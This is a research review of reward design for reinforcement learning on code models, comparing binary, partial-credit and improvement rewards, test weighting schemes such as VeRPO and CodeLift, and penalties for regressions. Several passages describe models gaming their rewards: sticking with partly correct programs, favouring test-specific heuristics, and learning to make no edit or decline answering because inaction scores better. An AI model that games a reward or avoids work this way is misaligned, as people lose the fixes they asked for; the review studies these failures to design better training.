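*COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows the model an earlier attempt, gives partial credit and explicitly rewards improvement. The model solves programming problems over several turns. After each program, it sees one public test that the program fails and then writes a revision. Hidden tests determine the score.

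Chen and colleagues generate the sequences of attempts once, in advance, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning for this setting generates them again after every update. A reference model makes 16 sequences of up to three programs for each problem. They drop sequences with no correct programs or only correct ones, as well as problems whose 16 first programs are all correct. They then take at most four sequences per problem, chosen so that the rewards vary as much as possible, and cut them after each turn. This gives about 13,000 fixed partial sequences for each of two 8-billion-parameter models.

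During training, the model receives a partial sequence and writes 16 attempts at only the next program, and GRPO compares the results. The filters control difficulty by removing tasks that every answer would fail or every answer would pass.

The reward has three parts. The correctness part depends on the pass rate P of the new program, in stages:

- 1.0 if it passes every test
- 0.2 if it passes at least half
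- 0 if it passes some, but fewer than half
- −0.1 if it passes none

The improvement part is 0.1 × (P − the best pass rate among the earlier programs in the sequence). The format part is −0.9 for a malformed answer. Otherwise, it is a bonus of up to 0.1 for longer reasoning and for certain keywords in it. The total is limited to between −1 and 1.

Chen and colleagues first tried the plain pass rate as the correctness part of the reward, but rejected it because models in preliminary runs learned to keep writing partly correct programs. They give no figures for this. The staged reward changes this incentive. Suppose the model can write either a safe program that always passes 9 of 10 tests or a risky one that passes all 10 half the time and none otherwise. The safe program gets the higher average reward under the pass rate (0.9 against 0.5), but the risky one does under the staged reward (0.45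 against 0.2).

The improvement part mostly reduces to 0.1 × P, a small pass-rate reward that ranks programs within a stage. All 16 rollouts continue the same frozen sequence, so they share the same best earlier pass rate, and GRPO removes it. The exception comes from the upper limit of 1. A correct, well-formed program always earns exactly 1, while a wrong one still loses 0.1 times the best earlier pass rate, so a strong earlier attempt widens the gap between right and wrong by up to 0.1.

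The format bonus matters more for groups that would otherwise give no signal. If all 16 programs are well formed and pass no tests, their rewards differ only in the bonus. GRPO divides these small differences by their tiny standard deviation, which produces advantages of ordinary size. The group now gives a signal, but it trains the model to reason at greater length, whether or not that improves the code.

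Chen and colleagues' method raised the share of LiveCodeBench problems solved after eight revisions from 22.7% to 31.7% for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and from 32.3% to 38.5% for Qwen3 8B. Ordinary single-program reinforcement learning, with a similar number of training prompts, brought the two models to 27.7% and 34.7%. Most of the gain was in revising. When Chen and colleagues applied their method to the Qwen model after ordinary training, its score rose by 1.0 point on first programs and by 3.3 points after eight revisions.

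The gains also depended on difficulty. Chen and colleagues sorted 250 held-out problems by the share of the reference model's sequences that contained a correct program. The success rate rose from 30.1% to 57.4% on problems where 25–50% did, but only from 2.1% to 7.9% where fewer than 25% did, and from 87.4% to 92.6% where more than 75% did. This fits the expectation that very hard and very easy problems more often produce groups of attempts that all fail or all pass, which give no signal under a pass-or-fail reward. However, the easiest problems had little room to improve, and the model was not trained on any of these 250 problems.

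Chen and colleagues report no run without the improvement part, so none of this shows that it helped. The algebra suggests that removing it would change little beyond the small pass-rate bonus.

They also found a risk in training on shown attempts. When they swapped the expected outputs of two public tests, models often abandoned correct programs to satisfy the false feedback. The trained Qwen model's success rate on such problems fell from 47.0% to 41.4% over eight revisions. When they added sequences with false feedback to the training data, the rate instead rose from 47.7% to 50.5%.

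### RefineRL

*RefineRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also puts earlier attempts in the prompt, but its reward doesn't compare the new program with them. A program that passes k of K tests before its first failure gets a reward of (k/K)². With 10 tests, passing the first adds 0.01 and passing the last adds 0.19. The order of the tests matters, because a program that fails the first test and passes the other nine gets 0.

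This reduces the reward for partial success less than the stages in *COBALT* do. A program that fails only the last of 10 tests earns 0.81, so in the example above the model would still earn more with the safe program than with the risky one, which averages 0.5.

Fu and colleagues collected about 4,200 attempts by the model on 4,500 problems. Some prompts show a failing test, while others only ask the model to recheck its work. For the rechecking prompts, they kept 40% of the failed attempts and 20% of the correct ones. GRPO has little to compare in either case, because few rollouts repair a failed attempt without a failing test to point at the bug, and nearly all rollouts preserve an attempt that is already correct.

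They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model with different rewards on the same data, and once more without the attempts. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with a single program on two versions of LiveCodeBench. "Linear" means k/K.

| Reward | Earlier attempts in the training data | Version 5 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 62.65 | 55.21 |
| Pass or fail | Yes | 64.22 | 55.36 |
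| Linear | Yes | 68.23 | 59.86 |
| Squared | Yes | 70.40 | 61.57 |
| Squared | No | 66.95 | 57.96 |

Partial credit made the largest difference. Replacing pass or fail with the linear reward added 4.0 and 4.5 points, and squaring it added about 2 more. Including the attempts added about 3.5 points, but it also nearly doubled the training set, so the extra data may explain some of the gain. The averages cover 16 evaluation runs and do not measure how much the results would vary between training runs. Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that a pass-rate reward sped up early learning without raising final performance.

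### The missing experiment

No published experiment on code appears to change only the reward from pass/fail to upgrade/downgrade. Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025) come close in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, where they trained a model to write a program and then revise it, and rewarded improvement between the two. Scoring both programs by pass rate instead of pass or fail raised the accuracy of the revisions from 51.2% to 54.2% on MBPP, a set of short Python problems. But both versions reward improvement, so the experiment tests the effect of partial credit, not the effect of rewarding improvement.

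For a fixed baseline attempt and binary correctness, the algebra already predicts that the comparison and a pass/fail reward will give the same result under GRPO. An experiment would be more useful for the sign rule applied to pass rates, where the strength of the baseline attempt matters. It would need to show every model the same baseline attempts and compare the sign rule with both a binary and a pass-rate reward. Otherwise, a gain from partial credit or from the text of the attempt could be mistaken for a gain from the comparison.

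## Does a denser signal lead to fully correct programs?

Partial credit produces a signal in many groups where a binary reward gives none, but on contest problems it has mostly not led to more correct programs. The most careful evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who trained the same models with both rewards. Their results also apply to a reward for the gain in pass rate over a fixed baseline attempt, because the baseline's score cancels when rewards are compared within a group. Partial credit has done better when the trainer weights the tests by difficulty and when it only serves to get a model started on tasks it cannot solve at all.

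### The controlled comparison

Li and colleagues trained models on 3,521 problems from LiveCodeBench and LeetCodeDataset and tested them on 403 newer problems. The three models were Qwen3-4B, a 7-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model. Each run had 768 updates and used each problem about 14 times. The two runs in each pair differed only in the reward. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

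| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, binary | Pass@1, pass-rate | Pass@16, binary | Pass@16, pass-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

At pass@1 the two rewards score almost the same, except on Qwen3-4B, where the binary reward leads by 2.2 points. At pass@16 the binary reward leads in all four pairs, but only by about 2 points. In the first pair, the binary run solved 15 test problems that the pass-rate run did not, and the pass-rate run solved 8 that the binary run did not. If the two rewards were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. Li and colleagues report no repeat runs, and the four pairs share the same test problems, so the results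 are stronger evidence that the pass-rate reward doesn't help than that it does harm.

The pass-rate reward sped up early learning under GRPO, but the binary run caught up, and the early lead was weaker under RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation may explain the difference, since it can enlarge the advantages of partly correct programs while fully correct ones are scarce. Because the early lead did not last, a short experiment would tend to favour the pass rate. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) compares the two rewards after only 100 updates and finds 61.0% on LiveCodeBench with the pass rate and 59.2% with the binary reward. It is unknown whether that lead would have lasted.

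The two rewards also taught the distilled model to solve nearly the same problems. Counting a training problem as solved if at least one sampled program passed every test, both GRPO runs solved 2,650 problems and neither solved 774, so they agreed on 97%. The other 97 problems split 52 to 45. If partial credit had opened up hard problems, the pass-rate run should have solved many that the binary run never did. (Two runs with the same reward would also disagree on some problems, but nobody measured how many.)

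Li and colleagues tried two fixes on the same model. The first gave more weight to tests that a panel of three models often failed. With it, the model scored 40.4% at pass@1 and 55.3% at pass@16, slightly below its results with the plain pass rate. The second used the pass rate for the first 256 updates and the binary reward for the remaining 512. With it, the model scored 40.6% and 57.8%, practically the same as with the binary reward throughout.

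### Where the extra signal points

Partial credit would add little if tests tended to pass or fail together, because most pass rates would then be 0 or 1. Li and colleagues checked this on the rewards from a training run, leaving out silent groups. Of the remaining groups, 77.5% contained three or more different reward values, and 47.2% of the programs in them had a pass rate strictly between 0 and 1. The signal was dense, so they turned to its direction, using a gradient probe:

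1. Take a model from early in the pass-rate run and find problems where none of its 16 rollouts passes every test. A binary reward gives no signal on these.
2. Have a stronger model, the full DeepSeek-R1, write solutions until one passes every test. This left 392 problems, each with a known correct program y*.
3. Record log π(y* | x), the log-probability that the model being trained gives to y*.
4. Make one small GRPO update from the 16 failed rollouts, without showing the model y*.
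5. Record the log-probability again. The change, Δ, is positive if the update made y* likelier.

A little calculus shows what Δ depends on. For a small step of size η,

Δ ≈ η · Σ Aᵢ kᵢ, where kᵢ = ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) · ∇ log π(y* | x)

The number kᵢ measures how much more likely y* becomes when the update makes rollout i more likely. GRPO's advantages add up to zero, so if every rollout had the same kᵢ, the sum would be zero too. The sum is positive only if rollouts with higher pass rates also tend to have higher kᵢ. The probe therefore tests whether rollouts with higher pass rates tend to be closer to the correct program, as measured by kᵢ.

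On most of the 392 problems, Δ was close to zero. Li and colleagues then added a rewritten version of y* to each group and gave it a reward of 1. This made Δ noticeably more positive under either reward function. On 20 randomly chosen problems, they also applied each rollout's update separately. In many of these groups, some rollouts raised the probability of y* and others lowered it, so the combined update had little effect on it.

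The probe did detect the helpful update from the added program, but this was an easy test, since a rewritten copy of y* resembles y* far more than an ordinary attempt would. Each problem also has many correct programs, and y* came from a different model, so an update could favour a correct program in the trained model's own style without making y* more likely. Small effects might also build up over hundreds of updates, which a one-step probe would miss. The training runs partly address these doubts, because if the probe had missed a large benefit, the pass-rate runs should have finished ahead, and they did not.

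### How a worse program gets a higher score

One problem asks for a program that replaces each entry in a grid of integers with the product of all the other entries, modulo 12345. In one group, a rollout multiplies all the entries together and divides by each entry in turn. This method is valid when no entry is zero, but on a large grid the product becomes so large that the program runs out of time. It passes 84% of the tests.

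A small change won't fix this program. Reducing the product modulo 12345 before dividing doesn't work, because 12345 is 3 × 5 × 823 and a number that shares a factor with it has no inverse modulo 12345. An efficient solution avoids division by multiplying the product of the entries before each position by the product of those after it, reducing modulo 12345 at each step.

Another rollout in the group contains a logical error and passes fewer tests, but Li and colleagues consider it a more useful starting point than the brute-force program. The pass-rate reward gives the brute-force program the larger advantage, so the update favours a method the model would have to abandon to write a fully correct solution.

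DeepSeek-R1 compared every failed rollout with y* and labeled the main error, to measure how common this is. A program counted as helpful if it was close to y* and a small patch would plausibly fix it. It counted as harmful if it used a different core algorithm, relied on a heuristic or on the particular tests, or was too slow. Of the 392 problems, 318 had both helpful and harmful rollouts. In 116 of those 318 (36.5%), the best-scoring harmful program passed more tests than the best-scoring helpful one. In 225 of the 392 (57.4%), at least one harmful program had a positive advantage while at least one helpful program had a negative one.

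In the other 202 problems in the first count, the best helpful program passed at least as many tests as the best harmful one, so the pass rate carries some information about which programs are worth building on.

The second count makes the problem look worse than it is, because a group of 16 is counted if at least one helpful and one harmful program are misplaced. Suppose a group has eight helpful and eight harmful programs, and the pass rate puts each one on the right side of the group average 80% of the time, independently. About 69% of such groups would still be counted.

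The second count also depends heavily on the judge. When Li and colleagues removed the candidate's pass rate from DeepSeek-R1's instructions, the count fell from 57.4% to 41.9%. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, it was between 21.5% and 26.6%, depending on the wording of the instructions. The first count varied much less, ranging from 28.8% to 37.4% across all the alternative wordings and judges.

Classing every slow program as harmful is also questionable. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained a series of models with pass/fail rewards that ignored tests above a certain input size. Lower size limits let more brute-force programs earn the reward. On hard problems, models trained with low limits ran out of time more often but gave fewer wrong answers, and all the models solved about the same number.

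In one problem, horizontal bars fall through a grid until something blocks them. The model trained only on small inputs tried a fast method and, when that failed, switched to the slower one of simulating the fall row by row. All five of its programs passed the full test suite. The model trained on every test kept patching the fast method, and all five of its programs failed. On another problem, about palindromes, brute force timed out every time. So whether a slow method can produce a correct program depends on the problem.

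### Larger models

Li and colleagues tested only models with 4 to 7 billion parameters, on Python contest problems. Zheng and colleagues also tried partial credit, on a 32-billion-parameter model. Their reward is 1/6 for passing every test with an input of up to 100 characters, 2/6 for passing every test up to 1,000, and so on in tenfold steps up to a million, with 1 for passing every test. A program that fails any test in the shortest group therefore gets no credit, even if it passes most of the others, whereas the plain pass rate would reward it. The reward curve was smoother during training, but the final solve rate was no higher than with a pass-or-fail reward. A version with continuous credit did slightly worse.

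This reward is exactly the average of six pass/fail rewards, one for each size limit and one for the full suite. Zheng and colleagues argue that rearranging the same test results into a finer score gives the model no information about why a program failed. They had somewhat more success when they put the failed program in a new prompt, along with statistics on its test results. The model then solved 62.6% of LiveCodeBench problems at pass@1, compared with 61.2% for a model that got the same number of extra attempts without that information. Gains were smaller and less consistent in their other settings.

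None of these experiments used a learned critic like the one in *CodeRL*. A critic could in principle reward only the correct parts of a failing program, so partial credit might work better with one.

### Weighting the tests

A pass rate depends on the test suite as well as the program. If forty tests check one simple case and two check a difficult one, the simple case counts twenty times as much. *Primal Generation, Dual Judgment* (2026), which trains a model to rank programs, uses pass/fail labels partly for this reason. *Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps partial credit but changes how much each test counts.

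The imbalance between easy and hard tests was measured on TACO, a large set of contest problems, using programs written by Qwen3-8B. A test counted as easy if more than 80% of the programs passed it. On 53% of the problems, more than 90% of the tests were already easy before training, and the share of easy tests grew as the model improved.

Their method, VeRPO, recalculates the weights for every group. If a share ρⱼ of the group's programs pass test j, its weight is approximately

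wⱼ = exp(−2ρⱼ) / (number of tests with a pass rate near ρⱼ)

The numerator gives harder tests more weight. The denominator divides the weight among tests of similar difficulty, so that a hundred easy tests don't outweigh a few hard ones by sheer number. A program's partial credit is the sum of the weights of the tests it passes. VeRPO computes an advantage from this partial credit and adds it to the advantage from a separate pass/fail reward.

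Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect with 100 easy tests, which 95% of programs pass, and 10 hard ones, which 20% pass. Program A passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones, while program B passes 50 easy tests and 5 hard ones. A scores higher on pass rate, by 0.82 to 0.50, and with the numerator alone, by 13.5 to 10.9. With the full weights, B scores higher, by 0.41 to 0.14. It is less clear that B should score higher, since a program that fails half of the easy tests may have a basic fault.

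They attribute the problem to easy tests inflating the group average. This explanation is incomplete, because a test that every rollout passes adds the same amount to every reward and cancels when the average is subtracted. If the algorithm subtracts the group average without dividing, passing test j adds wⱼ(1 − ρⱼ) to a program's advantage and failing it subtracts wⱼρⱼ, where wⱼ is the test's weight and ρⱼ is the fraction of programs that pass it. With every weight set to 1, passing a test that 95% of programs pass adds only 0.05, while failing it subtracts 0.95. Easy tests therefore mostly penalize the few programs that fail them, and a program that solves a hard test but fails several easy ones can end up below average.

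In the main experiments, Qwen3-8B could write up to four programs per problem, with test feedback after each. VeRPO's pass/fail reward shrinks by 5% with each program the model writes, so the model earns more for solving a problem in fewer attempts. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on LiveCodeBench and on a set of problems from the contest site Codeforces.

| Reward | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
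|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail, GRPO | 30.50 | 31.61 |
| Pass rate alone | 29.64 | 29.41 |
| Weighted partial credit alone | 31.14 | 37.62 |
| Shrinking pass/fail alone | 30.64 | 34.68 |
| Shrinking pass/fail and pass rate | 32.00 | 35.75 |
| Shrinking pass/fail and weighted partial credit (VeRPO) | 33.07 | 40.44 |

Rewarding the pass rate alone does worse than rewarding pass/fail on both sets, in line with the results of Li and colleagues. VeRPO beats GRPO by 8.8 points on Codeforces, but the shrinking pass/fail reward gives about 3 of those points without any partial credit. Adding the plain pass rate to that reward gives about 1 more point, while adding the weighted credit instead gives nearly 6.

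Codeforces is also the most favourable case for VeRPO. Averaged over six sets of problems, VeRPO led by 3.1 points when the model wrote several programs per problem and by 1.3 points when it wrote only one, the setting Li and colleagues studied.

It is hard to say why weighting helped here when it had failed for Li and colleagues. They weighted each test by a fixed difficulty label, so the weights did not change as the model improved, and they used no separate pass/fail reward. They also warn that their version may not match the method that inspired it, whose details are not public. The models, the training problems and the number of programs per problem also differed. When Xu and colleagues adapted VeRPO's weighting to repository tasks, it matched the binary reward on one benchmark and beat it by 3 points on a harder one.

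### Partial credit as a warm-up

All of these experiments used problem sets where the model already solved some of the tasks. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied tasks that the model never solved. They based their puzzles on *Manufactoria*, a browser game about factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry, and invented a small programming language for the solutions. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given pattern. Qwen3-4B failed all of these puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each.

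Training with a binary reward produced no improvement, as the formula for silent groups predicts when p is zero. With the pass rate as the reward, the average score rose for about 100 updates and then levelled off, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test. Sun and colleagues then took a model trained on the pass rate and switched it to the binary reward. For about 450 more updates, fewer than 1% of its programs were fully correct. Then the success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%, and the model also solved the puzzles held out for testing.

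Here the partial credit only had to lead to an occasional correct program. Each update used 768 rollouts, so even if only one program in a thousand were correct, more than half of the updates would include at least one correct program for the binary reward to reinforce. The puzzles in the family also share a strategy, so a solution to one helps with the others.

Li and colleagues found that the same two-stage schedule made no difference, probably because their model already wrote some correct programs that the binary reward could reinforce. The problems the model never solved were also of mixed kinds, so a lucky success on one would teach it less about the rest.

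The warm-up can also fail. On a harder family of puzzles, the pass rate rose a little and levelled off, but no program passed every test, so the binary reward had nothing to reinforce. A model can also reach a first success without partial credit. Sun and colleagues got the model to near-complete mastery of the original family by training it on easier puzzles and then on a related family about matching patterns. Replacing the pattern-matching family with one of similar difficulty about comparing numbers did not work.

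## Does scoring changes to a repository make the model afraid to edit?

Scoring changes to a repository can teach the model to avoid editing. Li and colleagues found that a pass-rate reward produced no lasting gain on contest problems. When Xu and colleagues tried the same reward on repository tasks, the model became worse than it had been before training, probably because a repository already passes most of its tests before the model changes anything. If the reward is the improvement over the original repository, making no edit scores zero, which is better than the average edit scores when edits break more tests than they fix.

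### Why leaving the code alone pays

To build a repository task, researchers take a change that developers really made and run the test suite on the versions before and after it. The two runs identify the fail-to-pass tests (which check the requested change) and the pass-to-pass tests (which check that nothing else broke). The labels depend on the pair of versions, as *StatePortal* (2026) notes, so a test that is fail-to-pass for one change can be pass-to-pass for the next.

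Suppose a task has 95 pass-to-pass tests and 5 fail-to-pass tests. The baseline attempt is the original repository, which passes 95 of the 100 tests.

| Patch | Tests passed | Improvement in pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 95 | 0 |
| Fixes all 5, breaks none | 100 | +0.05 |
| Fixes all 5, breaks 6 | 94 | −0.01 |
| Fixes none, breaks 20 | 75 | −0.20 |
| Stops the whole program from loading | 0 | −0.95 |

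The third patch meets every requirement in the issue but still counts as a downgrade. A patch can gain at most 0.05 for progress but lose up to 0.95 for a regression. A binary reward doesn't have this asymmetry. It gives 0 to every patch in the table except the second, so a failed attempt scores no lower than no attempt.

If an edit fixes all 5 tests with probability q and otherwise breaks k tests, it scores higher on average than doing nothing only when 5q > k(1 − q), which means q > k / (k + 5). With k = 20, the edit has to succeed more than 80% of the time.

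Real agents can fall well short of that. In *TDAD*, Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026) ran a 30-billion-parameter model on 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub issues. The model's 86 non-empty patches broke an average of 6.5 pass-to-pass tests each, out of about 107. With only 5 tests to gain per task, an agent like this would score below zero on average even if every patch fixed its issue. The average is high mainly because two patches caused 402 of the 562 failures, while 60 patches broke nothing.

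So the best policy under this reward is to edit only where success is likely enough. But a model in training may instead learn not to edit at all, much as models trained to revise their own answers can learn to repeat them. SCoRe was designed to prevent this repetition.

### The run that collapsed

All rollouts for an issue start from the same repository, so subtracting that repository's score from each rollout's score doesn't change the differences between them. A training run that rewards the plain pass rate therefore also tests the improvement reward.

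Xu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 4,455 Python issues, using RLOO with 8 rollouts per issue. They planned to stop any run whose validation score stayed below the untrained model's for 30 updates in a row. The pass-rate run met that condition, and its last evaluation was at update 50. The binary run kept improving on the untrained model and completed its planned 200 updates.

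Xu and colleagues measured the imbalance by rescoring a fixed set of patches. They grouped tests that run the same check on different inputs into one family, then compared patches that had a net loss of passing families with those that had a net gain. When patches were scored by pass rate, the average penalty for a loss was 3.71 times the average reward for a gain. An edit that could only result in that average loss or that average gain would have to succeed 79% of the time to be worth making.

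Xu and colleagues also found that, over three batches near the end of the pass-rate run, 58.3% of the total positive advantage went to patches that left the pass rate unchanged. This supports the idea that the model was learning to do nothing, but doesn't prove it, because a patch can edit code without changing any test result, and they don't report how many patches were empty. The batches also come from the end of a failing run, so the pattern may be a result of the collapse rather than its cause.

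Two other runs help to narrow down the cause. In one, Xu and colleagues gave harder tests fixed extra weight, and that run collapsed too. In the other, they replaced the pass rate with the harmonic mean of the fail-to-pass rate f and the pass-to-pass rate p:

reward = 2fp / (f + p)

A patch that changes nothing has f = 0 and earns 0, the lowest possible reward. The patch that fixes all 5 tests and breaks 6 earns 0.97. This run didn't collapse, as one would expect if the reward for inaction was the problem, so balancing progress and regression seems to have made partial credit safe. But partial credit doesn't seem to have helped, since the model solved 34.45% of SWE-bench Verified issues at pass@1, against 34.63% with the binary reward.

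In *CROCODIL*, Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to make smaller edits to Rust functions, with a reward that creates a milder incentive not to edit. The reward multiplies two scores. The first gives 0.2 for code that builds, up to 0.4 for passing tests the original function already passed, and up to 0.4 for passing tests it failed. The second falls as the edit grows relative to the developer's own edit.

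An unchanged function that still builds therefore earns about 0.6. A perfect edit the same size as the developer's earns 0.75, but one that changes about 1.4 times as many characters and lines as the developer's earns no more than leaving the function alone. After training, the model changed nothing in 19.94% of its outputs. It sometimes skipped small but necessary edits, such as carrying a renamed type through a function. Still, its success rate rose on code written by four of the five models tested, so rewarding inaction doesn't always lead to collapse.

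### How CodeLift reweights the tests

Xu and colleagues' own remedy, CodeLift, keeps partial credit but recalculates the value of each test for every group of rollouts:

1. Run all the final patches on all the tests.
2. Put tests together if exactly the same patches pass them. Put patches together if they pass exactly the same tests.
3. For each group of tests, find the share of patch groups that fail it.
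4. Divide these shares by their sum to get weights that add up to 1.
5. Score each patch by adding the weights of the test groups it passes.

Suppose four rollouts attempt the task with 95 pass-to-pass and 5 fail-to-pass tests. Two change nothing, one fixes 2 tests and breaks none, and one fixes all 5 and breaks 6. The two unchanged repositories behave alike, which leaves three patch groups. The tests fall into four groups:

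- Every patch passes 89 of the pass-to-pass tests, so these get a weight of 0.
- One patch group of the three fails the other 6 pass-to-pass tests, a share of 1/3.
- One patch group, the unchanged repositories, fails the 2 easier fail-to-pass tests, also a share of 1/3.
- Two patch groups fail the remaining 3 fail-to-pass tests, a share of 2/3.

The shares add up to 4/3, so the last three weights are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The advantages below use RLOO.

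| Patch | Pass rate | Advantage | CodeLift score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing (two rollouts) | 0.95 | −0.003 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Fixes 2, breaks none | 0.97 | +0.023 | 0.50 | +0.08 |
| Fixes 5, breaks 6 | 0.94 | −0.017 | 0.75 | +0.42 |

CodeLift clearly discourages inaction here, and it scores the downgrade as the best patch in the group. Counting the 6 broken tests once is sensible if they all check one function, but tests are also grouped when a single patch happens to break them all. If the last patch had broken all 95 pass-to-pass tests, they would form one test group with the same weight of 0.25, and the patch would still score 0.75. The test group would split if other rollouts broke some of those tests and not others, but with eight rollouts per issue, that may not happen. Still, a patch that passes every test always scores 1, so no partial solution can tie with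 a complete one.

One case recorded by Xu and colleagues shows the grouping working as intended. An issue in pandas, a Python data library, required adding deprecation warnings for three internal classes and removing those classes from a public list of names, while keeping an existing function working. One patch added the warnings but failed the other two requirements. It still passed 7 of 9 tests because each class had its own warning test. Another patch met the other two requirements but added no warnings, and it passed 6. The first patch has the higher pass rate, but CodeLift counts the three warning tests only once and scores the first patch 0.375 and the second 0.625.

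The other half of the method gives credit within a rollout. Whenever the agent runs its own tests, CodeLift saves a snapshot of the repository and later scores it on the hidden tests with the same weights. For the tokens that led to the snapshot, it adds the snapshot's score minus the final patch's score to the rollout's advantage. Under RLOO, this amounts to comparing the snapshot's score with the average final score of the other rollouts.

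In an issue from the NumPy library, an agent wrote a fix that passed all 8 tests, then rewrote it and broke 5 of them. The final patch had an advantage of −0.524. Snapshots allowed the correct fix to receive +0.143 while only the rewrite was penalised; without them, both would have received the −0.524.

### What CodeLift improved

CodeLift's ratio of regression penalty to progress reward was 1.08, compared with 3.71 for the pass rate on the same patches. In CodeLift's own run, 81.6% of the positive advantage went to patches that raised the pass rate. On average, 75.1% of its groups gave a signal, compared with 47.9% in the binary run. The difference in signal comes from the scoring rule and not from better patches, since a binary reward would have given a signal in only 48.1% of groups on CodeLift's own rollouts.

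The table gives the percentage of issues solved on SWE-bench Verified and on the Python part of SWE-bench Pro, where fixes usually span several files. "Final score only" is CodeLift without snapshots.

| Reward | Verified, pass@1 | Verified, pass@4 | Pro, pass@1 | Pro, pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 26.00 | 43.52 | 12.17 | 27.00 |
| Binary | 34.63 | 50.36 | 16.54 | 34.16 |
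| Harmonic mean | 34.45 | 51.62 | 16.92 | 32.56 |
| Harmonic mean with snapshots | 35.55 | 51.60 | 19.36 | 35.79 |
| CodeLift, final score only | 35.83 | 51.37 | 19.88 | 36.69 |
| CodeLift | 38.30 | 55.84 | 20.16 | 36.84 |

Reweighting the tests raised pass@1 by 1.2 points on Verified and 3.3 on Pro. Adding snapshots raised it by another 2.5 points on Verified but only 0.3 on Pro.

The gain from snapshots is hard to explain. CodeLift splits a rollout only where the hidden test results change between snapshots, and this produced just 1,047 intermediate segments in a run of roughly 107,000 rollouts. It would be surprising if changing the credit for about 1% of rollouts added 2.5 points. Variation between training runs could account for some of the gain, because Xu and colleagues trained each Qwen3 version only once. Their 95% interval for CodeLift's lead over the binary reward on Verified runs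 from 2.1 to 5.3 points, but it reflects only the choice of test issues, so the lead in a second training run might fall outside it.

Results from a second model are somewhat reassuring. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-Coder, a model of similar size specialised for code, on 1,100 issues from another dataset. On Verified, pass@4 was higher with CodeLift than with the binary reward, by 2.2 points under RLOO and 4.4 points under GRPO. On Pro, pass@1 was 34.59% before training. It barely changed with the binary reward (34.30% under RLOO and 34.77% under GRPO) but rose with CodeLift to 35.95% under RLOO and 35.76% under GRPO.

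Both experiments used only Python, and the snapshots rely on recognising the commands that run Python tests.

CodeLift also has a theoretical drawback, which is that its weights depend on the rollouts it is scoring, so the same patch can earn different scores in different groups. If the two rollouts that changed nothing were removed from the worked example, the other two patches would both score 0.5. Gao and colleagues showed that subtracting the group average can change the objective when rewards depend on the group. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they optimise a stand-in for final success, though the benchmark gains suggest that it was a reasonable one for these tasks.

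### What a downgrade should cost

CodeLift penalizes the average regression about as much as it rewards the average improvement. Nothing guarantees that this balance is right for software people depend on. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the code left by the last. In 23–43% of attempts, depending on the model, the agent broke a previously passing test while handling a later request. Agents repaired only 14–33% of failing tests, and requests failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often when they started from broken code than when the same requests started from the developers' code.

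Suppose a fix earns 1, a regression earns −λ and no edit earns 0. If an edit can only fix or break, its expected reward is positive when its chance of success exceeds λ/(1 + λ). A trainer who wants edits only above a confidence of t should therefore set λ = t/(1 − t), so a threshold of 90% needs a penalty of 9. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes this formula for wrong answers to questions. It adds that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but that this harm varies too much between uses.

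Cuadron and Gupta's figures allow a rough guess at λ for code. If a mistake stays in place for ten more requests and makes each of them 9 to 19 percentage points more likely to fail, it causes about one to two extra failures, so λ should be between 1 and 2. They measured only the effect on the next request, and they counted missing features as mistakes along with regressions, so the true figure could be quite different. If a team runs the whole test suite before accepting a patch, a regression that the suite catches does little more harm than a useless patch, and λ can be close to 0.

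A penalty that matches the real harm of breaking something may still be too large to train with. The agent that Alonso and colleagues tested fixed 31 issues and broke something in 26 patches. With these rewards, it would score higher by never editing if λ were above about 1.2. Stronger agents would still gain from editing at a much higher λ. Claude Opus 5.5, the best in Cuadron and Gupta's test, completed 84% of requests and broke no passing test in 77% of its 20-request chains.

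In experiments where models may answer "I don't know", too high a penalty for wrong answers can teach them to stop answering. Declining to answer closely parallels submitting an empty patch, since both earn 0. On logic puzzles, *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) found that penalties of 1 to 5 taught a model to skip mainly the hard ones, while a penalty of 20 taught it to skip them all. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) started from a model that was right 70% of the time, for which the break-even penalty is 0.70/0.30, or about 2.3. At four times that penalty, the model declined even problems it had always solved. At 1.25 times, it kept answering, because within 40 updates its accuracy had passed the 75% needed for answering to pay off. This suggests starting with a small penalty for downgrades and raising it as the model improves.

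*Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains why such a collapse is hard to reverse. Once a model rarely answers, few rollouts can teach it that answering sometimes earns a positive reward. Meanwhile, its average reward rises towards zero, so the training curve seems to show progress.

They also prove that GRPO can cancel the chosen penalty. If seven of eight rollouts leave the code alone and the eighth makes an edit, the edit's advantage is +2.65 if it earned a reward and −2.65 if it earned a penalty, regardless of the size of the reward or penalty. The effective penalty is then 1, so the model learns to edit whenever success is more likely than failure. A trainer who wants a stricter threshold would need RLOO or another method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

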